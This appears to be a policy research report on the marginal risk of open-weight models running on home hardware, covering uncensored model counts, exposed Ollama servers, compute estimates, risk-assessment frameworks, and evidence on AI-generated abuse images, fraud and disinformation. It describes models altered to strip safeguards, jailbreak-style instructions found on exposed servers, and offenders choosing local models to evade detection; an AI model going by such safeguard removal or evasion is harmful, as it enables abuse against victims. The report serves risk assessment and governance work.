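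In the most recent count, covering January 2024 to early March 2026, 10a Labs found 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies, an average of 2.4 copies per original. An AI model sorted the repositories into categories, and nobody checked a sample by hand, so the totals are approximate. *Learning From the Best* (2026) counted about 2.67 million public model repositories on the site in February 2026, so the originals and copies that 10a Labs found make up less than half a percent of the total.

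Download figures suggest that people use these models a good deal. The models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* averaged 15,461 downloads each, for a total of about 179 million. The tenth most popular had 2.6 million, so the top ten account for at least a seventh of the total. The number of people who downloaded the models must be far smaller than the number of downloads, since a rented server may download the same file again each time it starts. Hugging Face doesn't report how many different users download a model.

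The file formats also make it hard to tell how many downloads end up on home computers. More than half the repositories in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* use GGUF, the file format for llama.cpp, which suggests that their makers intended them for consumer hardware. But the most downloaded models are uncompressed, and many of those downloads may come from servers or from people who go on to make compressed copies. The study also tested 20 altered models, which complied with 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19% for unaltered ones. Small altered models sometimes complied as often as much larger ones. These results measure only compliance, and a small model that complies may still give a useless answer.

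The people who remove safeguards from models and the people who compress the results are mostly different. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 accounts that published original uncensored models and at least 1,011 that republished them in compressed form. Only 24% of the accounts that published originals also republished compressed versions, and most published a single original model. Republishing is much more concentrated, with three accounts publishing 52% of the compressed copies. The largest takes requests from users and has partly automated its work.

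Because of this concentration, Hugging Face could probably deter casual users for a while by closing a few large accounts, but that wouldn't remove the copies other people have already downloaded. One of the three largest accounts, with 936 compressed copies, disappeared from the site after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs says that copies of these models remain available elsewhere, but doesn't say how many.

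Making altered models has also become easier. A tool released in November 2025 automated work that had required some knowledge of how language models work internally. According to 10a Labs, the number of new uncensored models rose from about 89 per month before the release to about 338 per month after it, and the number of accounts making them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

But the supply of altered models may matter less than how easily people can run them. 10a Labs also searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for software that uses uncensored models. The number of new projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The increase began months before the new tool appeared, when Ollama was letting people install such models with one command. Of these projects, 43% mention Ollama in their instructions, while 14% mention direct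 downloads from Hugging Face. The timing doesn't prove that Ollama caused the increase, because the models were also getting better.

### Home computers that strangers can use

A person can also use a model on somebody else's computer without permission. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. The security research group SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys spent 293 days searching for computers exposed this way. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 of them in 130 countries. Slightly more than 30% were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026).

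The total is much higher than the number of computers open at any one time. More than a third appeared only once in the scans, while about 23,000 accounted for most of the sightings. In September 2025, Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) counted about 10,600 public Ollama computers, about 1,500 of which answered a test question. Someone looking for a free model on a given day would probably find a few thousand computers at most.

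In the survey, models with 8 to 14 billion parameters were also the most common size, and 72% of the model files used 4-bit formats. The most popular format, Q4_K_M, appeared on 48% of the computers. More than half the computers were on networks that include home internet providers, although another classification put only 32% on residential and telecom networks and another 32% with the largest cloud companies. SentinelLABS could not identify the network type of almost a fifth of the computers, which makes it hard to know whom to contact about abuse.

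At least 201 of the computers, about one in 900, used a standard set of instructions that told the model to ignore its safeguards. The true number is higher, because the researchers could see only the instructions that computers exposed to outsiders, and a model with altered weights needs no such instructions.

These figures describe people who exposed a computer to the internet, mostly by mistake. People who keep Ollama's default setting don't appear in a scan, so the survey can't estimate how many people run models privately, and it may miss careful criminals. SentinelLABS are more concerned about attackers who use the exposed computers to write spam or phishing emails. The owner would pay for the electricity, and any traffic sent through the computer would seem to come from an ordinary household. They describe this risk but don't measure how often it happens.

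### How much one machine can do

The speed of home hardware limits how much work users can get out of a model. On an RTX 5090, a dense model with 27 billion parameters could generate roughly 100 tokens a second at most, or 8.64 million tokens a day if it never stopped. GLM-5.2 would generate about 1.5 million a day at the 17.7 tokens a second reported for the previous Mac Studio.

How much work this allows depends on the task. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Qwen3.8 27B wrote about 110,000 tokens per task, so the gaming card could finish at most 78 such tasks in a day. A long agent task that used 10 million tokens would take more than a day, and one that used 100 million would take over 11 days. Agents also need time to read what their tools return. An email of 300 tokens takes three seconds, so the card could write 28,800 of them in a day.

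Data centres work on a much larger scale. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that the chips used to train a leading model can then run millions of copies of it at once. The next table compares one home computer with a data centre running a million copies, each at 100 tokens a second. It assumes that checking a program for security flaws takes 110,000 tokens, the same number as one of Artificial Analysis' tasks.

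| Job | Tokens in total | One home computer | A million copies in a data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write 1,000 short emails | 300,000 | 50 minutes | 3 seconds |
| Check one program | 110,000 | 18 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Check 1,000 programs | 110 million | 13 days | 18 minutes |
| Check a million programs | 110 billion | 35 years | 18 minutes |

A data centre is no faster than a home computer at checking a single program, because a model writes each token after the previous one. Its advantage is in work that can be split into many separate parts. A home user trying to break into one company may be able to wait for an answer, but nobody can check a million programs at home.

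The table's figures for home computers are somewhat low, because home computers can run several conversations at once, as data centres do, until the KV cache fills the memory. On an RTX 5090, the earlier example model with 32 billion parameters leaves room for about ten conversations of 5,000 tokens each. Running all ten, the card could generate at most about 575 tokens a second, or 50 million a day. Ten cards could generate at most about 500 million a day, still far below the trillions that the data centre in the table could generate.

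The large-operator assumption therefore still holds for misuse that needs scale. Sastry and colleagues similarly argue that governments can still use data on chips to find out who has the most inference capacity. Such a survey would miss the owner of a gaming computer but could find an organisation that runs thousands of agents.

### Does heavy use of inference make open weights less important?

Ord argues that open-weight models will matter less if AI progress comes to depend on inference. For years, developers improved their models mainly by spending more on training, and users of open-weight models got the benefit for free. Reasoning models can improve their answers by writing more before they respond, but whoever runs the model pays for that each time. If most progress came from longer reasoning, a downloaded model would be less useful and less dangerous, since few users could afford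 to run it at its best.

As a rule of thumb, Ord suggests:

> effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Under the rule, a hundredfold increase in inference (two orders of magnitude) counts as about a 25-fold increase in training (1.4 orders of magnitude). Suppose a model normally writes 10,000 tokens to solve a problem. At 100 tokens a second, a home computer needs less than two minutes. With a hundred times as much reasoning, it needs almost three hours, and with ten thousand times as much, more than eleven days. A company with a data centre could run many attempts at once and choose the best.

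Small models in 2026 partly support this. Qwen3.8 27B gets some of its high scores by reasoning for almost half an hour per task. One person with one problem can still wait that long, so this much reliance on inference slows home users down but doesn't prevent them from using the model.

Falling costs also weaken the argument. Kembery cites an estimate that better methods halve the computing needed to train a language model to a given level about every eight months, and Ord estimates that better methods and chips together cut training costs about fourfold a year. These figures are for training, so they are only indirect evidence about the cost of inference. Qwen3.8 27B is a more direct example. It came close to GLM-5.2's index score two months after GLM-5.2's release, and on an RTX 5090 it should write about four or five times as fast as GLM-5.2 does on the previous Mac Studio. It may need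 more tokens for each answer, though, which would cancel some of the gain.

Distillation is a stronger objection, and Ord discusses the idea behind it at length. A developer can use a huge amount of computation on inference once, then train a model to give the improved answers directly. Google DeepMind trained its Go program AlphaGo Zero this way. The program began with a model that suggested promising moves without looking ahead. A search program ran this model thousands of times to look many moves ahead, and so found better moves than the model could alone. DeepMind then trained the model to predict the result of the search, and repeated the process with the improved model.

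Language models can benefit from a similar process, most easily in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. If the developer then releases the weights, users benefit from that inference without paying for it. Ord therefore limits the argument about open weights to inference done when people use the model. The distilled versions of DeepSeek's R1 are an example of inference spent during training. A distilled model usually still has to reason at length, so distillation reduces but doesn't eliminate the user's costs.

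Some harmful tasks also need little inference. According to Ord, extra reasoning helps most with problems that take people a long time or have answers that can be checked. Writing a believable fake message from a bank is fairly quick and easy, and an hour of reasoning probably won't make the message much better.

On hard problems, a patient user can partly make up for limited hardware by running a model for longer. Ord points out that people could use perhaps 100,000 times the normal amount of inference on a small number of important tasks, although many methods stop improving long before that. For the 10,000-token problem, this would mean a billion tokens, which would take the home computer almost four months. Someone might be willing to wait that long for one answer, but would have to rent a data centre to get a thousand.

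## How marginal risk is assessed, and where local inference enters

More people can run a released model if it works on home computers, but that doesn't necessarily lead to more harm. Marginal risk also depends on what those people can do with the model that they couldn't do before. Researchers and officials worked out how to make this comparison in 2023 and 2024, but they paid fairly little attention to the hardware a user needs.

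### Six steps

An influential method comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They argue that most earlier studies failed to show whether open-weight models made a harm more likely. A language model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, for example, but so can the internet. Their method adapts threat modelling, a practice from computer security, and has six steps:

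1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe how much of this risk exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and laws.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk, including with AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

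Criminals already send phishing emails, and email filters catch many of them, whether a person or a model wrote the text. Releasing an open-weight model adds risk only if more phishing emails get through, or if the ones that do are more convincing.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse. They found six of the analyses incomplete, and four contained no evidence of marginal risk. They stress that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't show on its own that open-weight models have increased the risk. Some of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, but the steps themselves don't favour either answer. When Kapoor and colleagues tried the method themselves, they found that the marginal risk was low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for sexual images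 altered without a person's consent.

Hardware affected only Kapoor and colleagues' result for images. They concluded that stopping the spread of image models is generally not feasible, because many run on an iPhone or a MacBook. Otherwise they treat local inference mostly as a benefit, because it lets hospitals and banks use a model without sharing their data. They also note that the cost of computing may keep some people from using a released model, and that local use is especially hard to monitor. An assessor can include hardware in the first step, as one of the attacker's resources, or in the last, as one of the assumptions. An assessor who leaves it out will treat a model that needs eight data-centre chips and one that runs on a laptop as equally accessible.

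The method isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't compare the risks with the benefits. It also can't cover harms that nobody has thought of yet.

### What the NTIA counts as marginal

The NTIA's *Background* chapter, from its 2024 report on open weights, defines marginal risk as the additional risk that widely available weights introduce compared with closed models or other technologies. A risk has to meet three conditions to count:

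- It must be greater with open weights than with closed ones.
- It must be greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from AI models outside the report's scope, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
- It must come from future releases and go beyond the risk from weights that are already public.

The last condition exists because nobody can recall released weights. A restriction works best on models that developers haven't released yet, so the NTIA wants to know what risk those models would add.

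The 10-billion-parameter limit is a problem for assessing models on consumer hardware because it excludes those that fit most easily on an ordinary laptop. At 4.5 bits per weight, a 10-billion-parameter model takes up less than 6 gigabytes. The rule also makes the excluded models part of the baseline. If a 7-billion-parameter model became as useful to criminals as a 70-billion-parameter one, the larger model would add no marginal risk, and the assessment would still leave out the smaller one's risk.

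The NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* recognises part of this problem. It calls excluding smaller models a limitation, because better training can allow a newer model below the limit to match an older one above it. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, had told the NTIA that smaller models can carry similar risks and are much harder to contain. That is a good reason to include them in the baseline, but also to assess them in their own right.

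The NTIA also admits that its three conditions are difficult to test. Most research is on models already released and is of little help in predicting the risk a future model will add. Evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might therefore appear only after its release.

### Severe harm and irreversible release

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) concentrates on the worst outcomes a release could have, especially serious physical harm and the disruption of key services, for instance through a new biological weapon or an attack on the power grid. It accepts that publishing software and AI models has mostly done more good than harm so far, but expects that some highly capable models will soon be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. Because no one can undo a release, a developer who waits for proof of danger may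 get it too late.

Seger and colleagues also consider what attackers could do without the release. They borrow the term "counterfactual possession" from Shevlane and Dafoe, who studied when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. Counterfactual possession is how likely an attacker or defender would be to get the same knowledge without publication, which is essentially the comparison behind marginal risk.

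Shevlane and Dafoe also consider whether people can use the knowledge, how many will work on defences, whether good fixes exist, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt them. For ordinary software, these considerations usually favour publishing flaws, because attackers would probably find them anyway and automatic updates can deliver a complete fix. For highly capable AI models, Seger and colleagues tentatively expect publication to favour attackers, because fixes are often partial and people may not install them.

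The disagreement between the two groups is largely about the burden of proof. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven analyses, including Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks, and found no evidence of marginal risk in that discussion. This is a fair criticism of a claim about existing models, but it is less damaging to an argument about future ones, since nobody can yet observe how people misuse them. But the severity of a possible attack can't replace the comparison with existing tools. If an attacker could do the same thing just as easily without the model, releasing it adds nothing to the risk.

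Seger and colleagues say the most about hardware. They acknowledge that few people have the skill and computing power to run and modify highly capable models, but give several reasons not to rely on that limit. They estimate that Meta's Llama 2 70B cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, but running it took two data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which anyone could rent for about $4 an hour in total. An attacker may also need only a few answers, such as the location of one critical flaw in an important system.

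The calculation assumes rented chips and uncompressed weights of about 129 gigabytes. When compressed to 4.5 bits per weight, the same model runs on a well-equipped laptop. Llama 2 is long outdated, but the point about access has since become stronger.

### Risk as a sum over groups

The likely number of attackers, their access to a model, and the severity of the harm can all go into one formula:

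> added harm = sum over all groups of (number of actors × share able to run the model × extra chance of success × harm per success)

The extra chance of success is an actor's chance with the new model minus their chance with the tools they already have. The formula sums over separate groups of actors because a professional team and a lone beginner differ in nearly every factor.

Local inference affects some of these factors more than others. The extra chance of success has four rows in the table because it depends on several things.

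| Factor | Effect of local inference |
|---|---|
| Number of actors | Possibly a small increase, if some people try things at home that they wouldn't risk on a rented server |
| Share able to run the model | A large increase if the model fits on common machines |
| Extra chance: the model's capability | None, or a small decrease from heavy compression |
| Extra chance: avoiding notice | An increase, because no operator can see the requests |
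| Extra chance: time to keep trying | An increase, because no host can withdraw the model |
| Extra chance: obstacles outside the computer | None, since the actor still needs materials, laboratory skills or a way to collect stolen money |
| Harm per success | None in most cases, but slow hardware limits harms that depend on volume |

The share of people able to run a model can grow after its release, even though the weights stay the same. Someone may publish a smaller version, or better software may make it usable on cheaper machines, as happened with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers repeat their safety tests after any important change to a model's training, design, tools or form of release. Their list doesn't include new hardware or compression by outsiders, so a developer could follow the recommendation and still miss a large increase in access.

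Having more time to use a model matters only as long as the actor can't get a better one. Anyone who kept a copy of Llama 2 can still use it, but that adds almost nothing to the risk today because much better models are free. An old copy would matter more if developers made later models harder to misuse, or stopped releasing them.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose 50 capable groups and 5,000 weaker actors want to carry out some attack. All the numbers in this example are invented, and it ignores how bad each success would be. The capable groups can all run the new model, on rented servers if necessary, and it raises each group's chance of success by 0.001. This adds 50 × 0.001 = 0.05 successes on average.

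Suppose that 1% of the weaker actors, or 50 people, manage to use the model if it needs a data centre, and 60%, or 3,000 people, do if it runs on a home computer. The next table gives the expected number of extra successes, including the 0.05 from the capable groups.

| Extra chance for each weaker actor | 1% can run the model | 60% can run the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.0505 | 0.08 |
| 0.0001 | 0.055 | 0.35 |

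Wider access raises the total by a little more than half in the first row and more than sixfold in the second. Wide access therefore matters most when a model helps unskilled people. If only experts can use its answers, the total stays close to 0.05 no matter how many people have the model on their laptops.

If 3,000 weaker actors can run the model, they add as many successes as the capable groups once each one's chance of success rises by about 0.000017, a sixtieth of the rise for each capable group. With any larger gain, they account for most of the total. But if the attack includes a step that written advice can't help with, such as delicate laboratory work, their chances may barely rise, and even 3,000 of them would add almost nothing.

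For a catastrophic attack, the chance of even one success matters more than the average number. If attempts succeed or fail independently, this chance is:

> chance of at least one extra success = 1 − e^(−expected extra successes)

In the second row of the table, it rises from about 5% to about 30%. For lesser crimes, an assessor would also need to consider how much harm each success causes. If a weaker actor's success caused only a tenth as much harm as a capable group's, the second row would give the same weighted totals as the first.

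The example probably exaggerates the effect of home computers in one respect. Some companies already host models without safeguards, so more than 1% of the weaker actors could use such a model without owning suitable hardware. If 30% could, the total in the second row would start at 0.2 instead of 0.055, and home computers would raise it by 75% rather than sixfold. However, requests to a host can leave records, and some of these actors might avoid hosted models for that reason.

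The example also leaves out the benefit of avoiding notice, which applies to capable groups too. Suppose cloud companies would have stopped a fifth of these groups' attempts. If the groups moved the work to their own machines, each group's gain would rise from 0.001 to 0.00125, and their combined contribution to the total would rise from 0.05 to 0.0625.

Assessors lack reliable values for most of these factors. For example, no one knows how many people would attempt a given attack. Researchers can measure the extra chance of success more directly by giving volunteers a task with and without a model, though they have to use harmless substitutes for the most dangerous tasks. Even with rough numbers, two people can use the formula to find out what they disagree about. One may think that a model hardly helps beginners, while the other may think that few beginners could run it.

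### Choosing the baseline

The extra chance of success depends on what the actor could have used instead. Suppose the new model gives a weaker actor a 0.0002 chance of success. This table covers the 3,000 weaker actors from the example, with invented chances of success for four other tools.

| Alternative to the new model | Chance with the alternative | Extra chance with the new model | Extra successes among 3,000 actors |
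|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 0.00010 | 0.00010 | 0.30 |
| Closed model with working safeguards | 0.00011 | 0.00009 | 0.27 |
| Earlier open-weight model on the actor's disk | 0.00016 | 0.00004 | 0.12 |
| Closed model with broken safeguards | 0.00018 | 0.00002 | 0.06 |

The release adds five times as much risk when the baseline is web search as when it is a closed model whose safeguards have failed. All four figures are correct. The comparison with web search counts all the risk AI has added so far, while the comparison with an earlier open-weight model counts only what this release adds.

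Kapoor and colleagues suggest comparing an open release with a more restricted one, such as access through an API, but they warn against assuming that closed models are safe. If people can easily bypass a closed model's safeguards, an open-weight model with the same abilities may add little risk. But only the closed model's operator can notice repeated attempts and block the user, and comparing the two models' answers would not show this difference.

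A hosted model is therefore not a full substitute for a person who wants to stay unobserved, even if it is much better. The right baseline for them is the best model that already runs on their own machine. For example, Qwen3.8 27B nearly matched GLM-5.2's index score, so it added little for groups that could already rent a server for the larger model. For someone with a single gaming graphics card, it was a clear advance over earlier small models.

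The NTIA's condition about earlier releases could lead an assessor to overlook the risk from wider access. The weights of GLM-5.2 were already public, so a small model with the same abilities would seem to add no risk, even though far more people can run it. An assessor can avoid this by choosing a separate baseline for each group in the sum. The baseline would be the best open-weight model of any size for capable groups, and the best one that fits on a home computer for people who rely on one. Hosted models are still a reasonable baseline for a scammer who doesn't mind having their activity logged.

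Tse and colleagues recommend basing the amount of testing on how an open-weight model compares with the best closed models, with the most intensive testing for those that surpass them and simpler checks for those well behind. This makes sense for the most capable open-weight models, which the framework is meant for. If applied to all open-weight models, it would let small ones through with little scrutiny, even when one is the first to bring a dangerous capability to home computers, because small models usually trail the leaders by months.

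Developers can also use other baselines. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, lists human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, and the company's own previous model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) divides baselines into those without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, and those that include the riskiest models already available. It reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which kind they use. Two companies can therefore both report a low marginal risk while measuring it against different kinds of baseline. Zhang notes that results are hard to interpret without a shared baseline, and that agreeing on one is often difficult.

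### How small increases add up

If the baseline includes all existing models, every release raises it for the next one. Suppose a regulator rejects any model that would add more than 0.05 expected successes, and developers release ten models that each add 0.04. All ten pass, and together they add 0.4, eight times the limit. If the regulator had measured each model against the situation before the first release, the second model would have failed because the total would have reached 0.08.

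The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns of a "boiling frog" problem, named after the story of a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating up. Bengio and colleagues repeat the warning in the 2026 edition, saying that small increases in risk over successive releases can compound into a substantial total increase, even if each one looks acceptable.

Open weights make a rise in the baseline harder to reverse. If a company withdraws a dangerous hosted model or repairs its safeguards, people lose a tool, and the baseline falls. A model saved on people's own computers stays in the baseline until something better replaces it. Competition can also push the baseline up. According to GovAI, some companies' safety policies allow them to weaken their own safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. The least careful developer could then set the standard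 for everyone else.

Some critics reject the idea of marginal risk. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls it an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. The post imagines a laboratory working on dangerous viruses with security so poor that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Few people would find this acceptable just because other laboratories were equally careless. The NTIA similarly says that the existence of unsafe models doesn't make it wise to release another.

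A project's marginal risk can be small because the project is safe, or because the situation is already so bad that one more dangerous project hardly changes it. An example in the comments on *marginal risk is bs* has three developers, each with an independent risk of 80%. If this is the risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them causes one is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. Without the third developer, it would be 96%. The third developer's marginal risk is therefore only 3.2 percentage points, even though its own project has an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe.

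Still, there are good reasons to keep the test. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* argues that the test helps keep restrictions in proportion to the risk. If a model adds no risk beyond that of the models people already have on their disks, banning it removes its benefits without protecting anyone. Without such a comparison, a regulator could also attribute dangers from search engines or older models to the newest model. GovAI also points out that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than total risk.

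The main proposals would therefore keep the marginal risk test for individual releases and add a check on accumulated risk. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* says that companies or regulators must decide how much risk is tolerable, then hold that limit steady as models improve. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers regularly review whether the overall growth in capabilities calls for a different threshold. Measuring every model against the technology of 2023 would also reveal the accumulated increase in risk, but this will get harder as search engines and other everyday tools add AI.

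Better defences can also lower the total. According to the 2025 report, they could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. In the formula, they reduce the chance of success or the harm per success, even when people run a model at home, where no one can monitor them.

A developer can measure the risk its own model adds, but no single developer is responsible for the combined risk of everyone's releases, so a government or an independent institute would probably have to track it. For models on consumer hardware, a tester could run the same tests on the same machine every year, using the best model then available that fits on, say, a 32-gigabyte graphics card. The results would show how much one person can do at home, even if each release had added little.

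## Evidence on image abuse, fraud and cyberattack

Sexual images of children and non-consensual sexual images of adults are the harms associated with open-weight models that are most clearly linked to home computers. Researchers have shown that a model running on a home computer could do much of the work involved in fraud and cyberattacks, but investigators can seldom tell which model a criminal used or where it ran.

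### Sexual images

Image models are small compared with language models. Stable Diffusion XL, a popular open-weight image model, has about 3.5 billion parameters. These take up 7 gigabytes at 16 bits, so a gaming computer or a good laptop can run the model without compression. Users can also train a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) on an ordinary laptop. This small add-on file steers a model towards a particular person or subject without changing the model's own weights.

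The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse images online and gets them removed, has legal permission to view such material. Its analysts also read dark-web forums where offenders trade advice. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) calls open models that run locally "the tool of choice" for offenders. In December 2025, the analysts found 202 add-on models on one forum, including some that reproduced the likeness of known abuse victims or child actors.

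The forums also provide unusually direct evidence of why offenders prefer local models. Members warn each other against cloud services such as Grok, xAI's chatbot, because the provider could keep records and identify them. Some forums ban anyone who uses such a service to make abuse images. IWF warned in a 2023 report, quoted in TechInformed's *Internet set to become awash with AI generated child abuse images*, that offenders could make images "offline, with no opportunity for detection".

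The privacy of locally run models may also draw in people who would otherwise not offend. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) lists the anonymity of these models among the circumstances that could make offending easier. Its argument is based on a general theory of sexual offending, so it supports the possibility of this effect but doesn't measure its size.

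IWF's counts show how much AI-generated material its analysts find:

| Material | 2024 | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse | 13 | 3,443 | – |
| AI-generated still images of child sexual abuse | about 7,000 | about 4,600 | 6,310 |
| Children's reports of faked sexual images of themselves | – | 397 | 420 |

The figures for still images in 2024 and 2025 are estimates, calculated by subtracting videos from the combined total of images and videos. IWF found 8,029 images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The 2026 figure comes from Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) and covers stills only.

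The counts in the table changed unevenly. Videos went from almost none to thousands in one year, while still images fell by about a third and then passed the previous year's total within six months. Offenders may have switched to video in 2025, but the counts also depend on where analysts look and how much time they have.

None of these counts shows how many images came from home computers. IWF doesn't break them down by tool, and offenders can strip out the hidden data that sometimes records which software made an image. Some images are now so realistic that analysts recognise them as synthetic only because they know the victim and know that the scene never happened, so they may be counting other AI images as photographs. IWF also can't see what people keep on their own machines or share over encrypted networks, where it expects a substantial part of the material to be. The children's reports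 are even harder to interpret because, as CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) points out, they include images that may have been made with ordinary editing software.

The baseline of child sexual abuse material made without AI is already large. IWF responded to more than 300,000 reports of such material in 2025, according to CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025* (2026), and AI still accounts for a small share. But the AI material can still do serious harm. Offenders have trained add-on models on photographs of a woman, now in her twenties, whose abuse as a small child IWF has documented for years. They can use these models to make new images of her indefinitely. They can also make images of children whom nobody has physically abused. AI videos also tend to be more extreme. IWF put 65% of them in its most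 severe category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

The IWF says there is no evidence for the argument that synthetic images could reduce harm by replacing real ones. It cites a Finnish survey in which 37% of 5,171 respondents said they had sought contact with children after viewing abuse material. The survey is from 2021, before good image models were public, so it doesn't measure the effect of synthetic images. It also can't show that viewing abuse material caused the behaviour.

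Hosted services are also part of the baseline, and for images of adults they may matter more than home computers. In December 2025, the detection company Copyleaks estimated that Grok was producing about one nonconsensual sexualised image per minute. That would be around 10,000 a week, more than all the AI images and videos IWF found that year. The two counts aren't comparable, though, because Copyleaks included adults and images that may be legal. xAI announced restrictions after a public outcry.

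Nobody could restrict how people used DeepNude, a 2019 program that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, describes DeepNude's model as light enough to run on ordinary hardware. People downloaded the program more than 95,000 times in the first week. Copies appeared on other sites after the original download page closed, and Puri reports that criminals still use programs derived from it to blackmail people.

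Teenagers who make fake nudes of their classmates mostly use "nudify" apps and similar services rather than running a model themselves. These services generally run on the provider's servers, so the teenager needs only a phone, though the provider may well use an open-weight model. In a Spanish case from 2023, 20 girls came forward as victims of such apps, and the police identified 11 boys. In South Korea in 2024, groups on the messaging service Telegram produced thousands of fakes across more than 200 schools, universities and military units, and over 80% of those arrested were teenagers.

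Local models therefore probably account for most of the material produced in forums that forbid cloud services, but for much less of the abuse in schools. The evidence also concerns models that developers released years ago. Anyone with a gaming computer can already download and run a capable image model, so a new model adds to the risk mainly if it makes more convincing pictures, produces better video or runs on cheaper machines.

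### Fraud and disinformation

Puri mainly examines how little computing power digital crime needs. The study starts with test results for more than 5,000 language models from a public ranking on Hugging Face. Puri averaged each model's scores on six benchmarks. For the models that had passed a given average by a given date, Puri then recorded the 25th-percentile size, meaning that a quarter of them were smaller. For an average of 35%, this size fell about tenfold in a year. It also fell for the other averages tracked (30%, 40%, 45% and 50%).

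The paper came out in January 2026, but its references suggest that the data end in spring 2025. A score of 35% was far below the 52% average of the best model in the ranking. The method may also exaggerate the trend, because the 25th percentile falls whenever people upload many small models, even if the smallest model that can reach the score stays the same size. Puri adds that developers may have tuned models to the benchmarks. Even so, a large fall in size is consistent with the progress of small models since then.

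Puri then estimated the computing power needed to copy four real campaigns with models of up to 30 billion parameters:

- An email fraud cost the network equipment company Ubiquiti more than $46 million in 2015. The simulated version sends about ten emails to each of 1,000 employees over two weeks.
- A network of 13,000 automated accounts posted about 65,000 tweets around the Brexit referendum.
- DeepNude is the model for a campaign that makes about 100,000 fake nude images for blackmail.
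- In a voice-cloning fraud, software listens to the victim on the telephone, writes a reply and speaks it in a relative's voice, all within a second or two.

For each campaign, Puri measured the computation needed to generate a single text, image or stretch of speech on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip from 2017. This figure, multiplied by the number of items and divided by the length of the campaign, gives the required computing speed. Because the length of the emails and the size of the attacker's model are uncertain, Puri repeated the calculation many times with random values from a plausible range. Puri then multiplied the upper estimates by ten to allow for extra work, such as researching the victims.

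One V100 or one Apple M2 Ultra, the chip in an older Mac Studio, could cover much of the estimated range for every campaign. Ten V100s would exceed the highest estimates, and Puri says a buyer could get them second-hand for thousands of dollars.

The speed of an RTX 5090, at most about 100 tokens a second with a 27-billion-parameter model, gives a rough check.

| Campaign | Simulated output | Duration of the campaign | Writing time on one RTX 5090 |
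|---|---|---|---|
| Email fraud | 2,500–25,000 emails of 100–500 tokens | 15–30 days | 42 minutes to 35 hours |
| Brexit accounts | 50,000–100,000 posts of 50–100 tokens | 15–30 days | 7 to 28 hours |

These times exclude prompt processing, but the card would still finish in a fraction of the time available. The blackmail campaign needs one image every 29 to 115 seconds, and a gaming card generates one in a few seconds. For the telephone fraud, the card could generate a 30-token reply in 0.3 seconds, leaving the rest of the time for the speech models.

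The simulation measures only whether a computer is fast enough. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully shown that models under 30 billion parameters can carry out these campaigns successfully, but expects that they soon will be able to, if they can't already. Puri cites some indirect evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues found that political messages written by models with as few as 7 billion parameters were about as persuasive as those written by many larger models. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5, a closed model, wrote deceptive emails as effective as those of human experts. Puri notes that several open models under 32 billion parameters have since overtaken Claude 3.5 in a ranking based on users' votes, but those users were judging how helpful the answers were, which doesn't necessarily show how well a model can deceive people.

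The choice of examples is a bigger problem for assessing marginal risk. Criminals defrauded Ubiquiti and somebody ran the Brexit accounts years before useful language models existed. The simulation shows that a home computer could now write the text for such campaigns, but not that more of them would succeed as a result. The simulated email fraud also assumes that the attackers have already broken into company email accounts, which is arguably the harder part. A language model could still save criminals a lot of labour, particularly if they write to victims in a language they don't speak.

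Puri also compares the campaigns with five ordinary uses of AI and concludes that each of the five needs more computing than any of the campaigns. If so, a rule strict enough to stop the campaigns would also stop a great deal of legitimate work. But the study's own numbers don't fully support the comparison. A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token:

> operations = 2 × parameters × tokens

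For the Brexit campaign, the smallest case, with 2 billion parameters and 2.5 million tokens, takes 2 × 2 billion × 2.5 million operations, or 10,000 trillion. The largest, with 30 billion parameters and 10 million tokens, takes 600,000 trillion.

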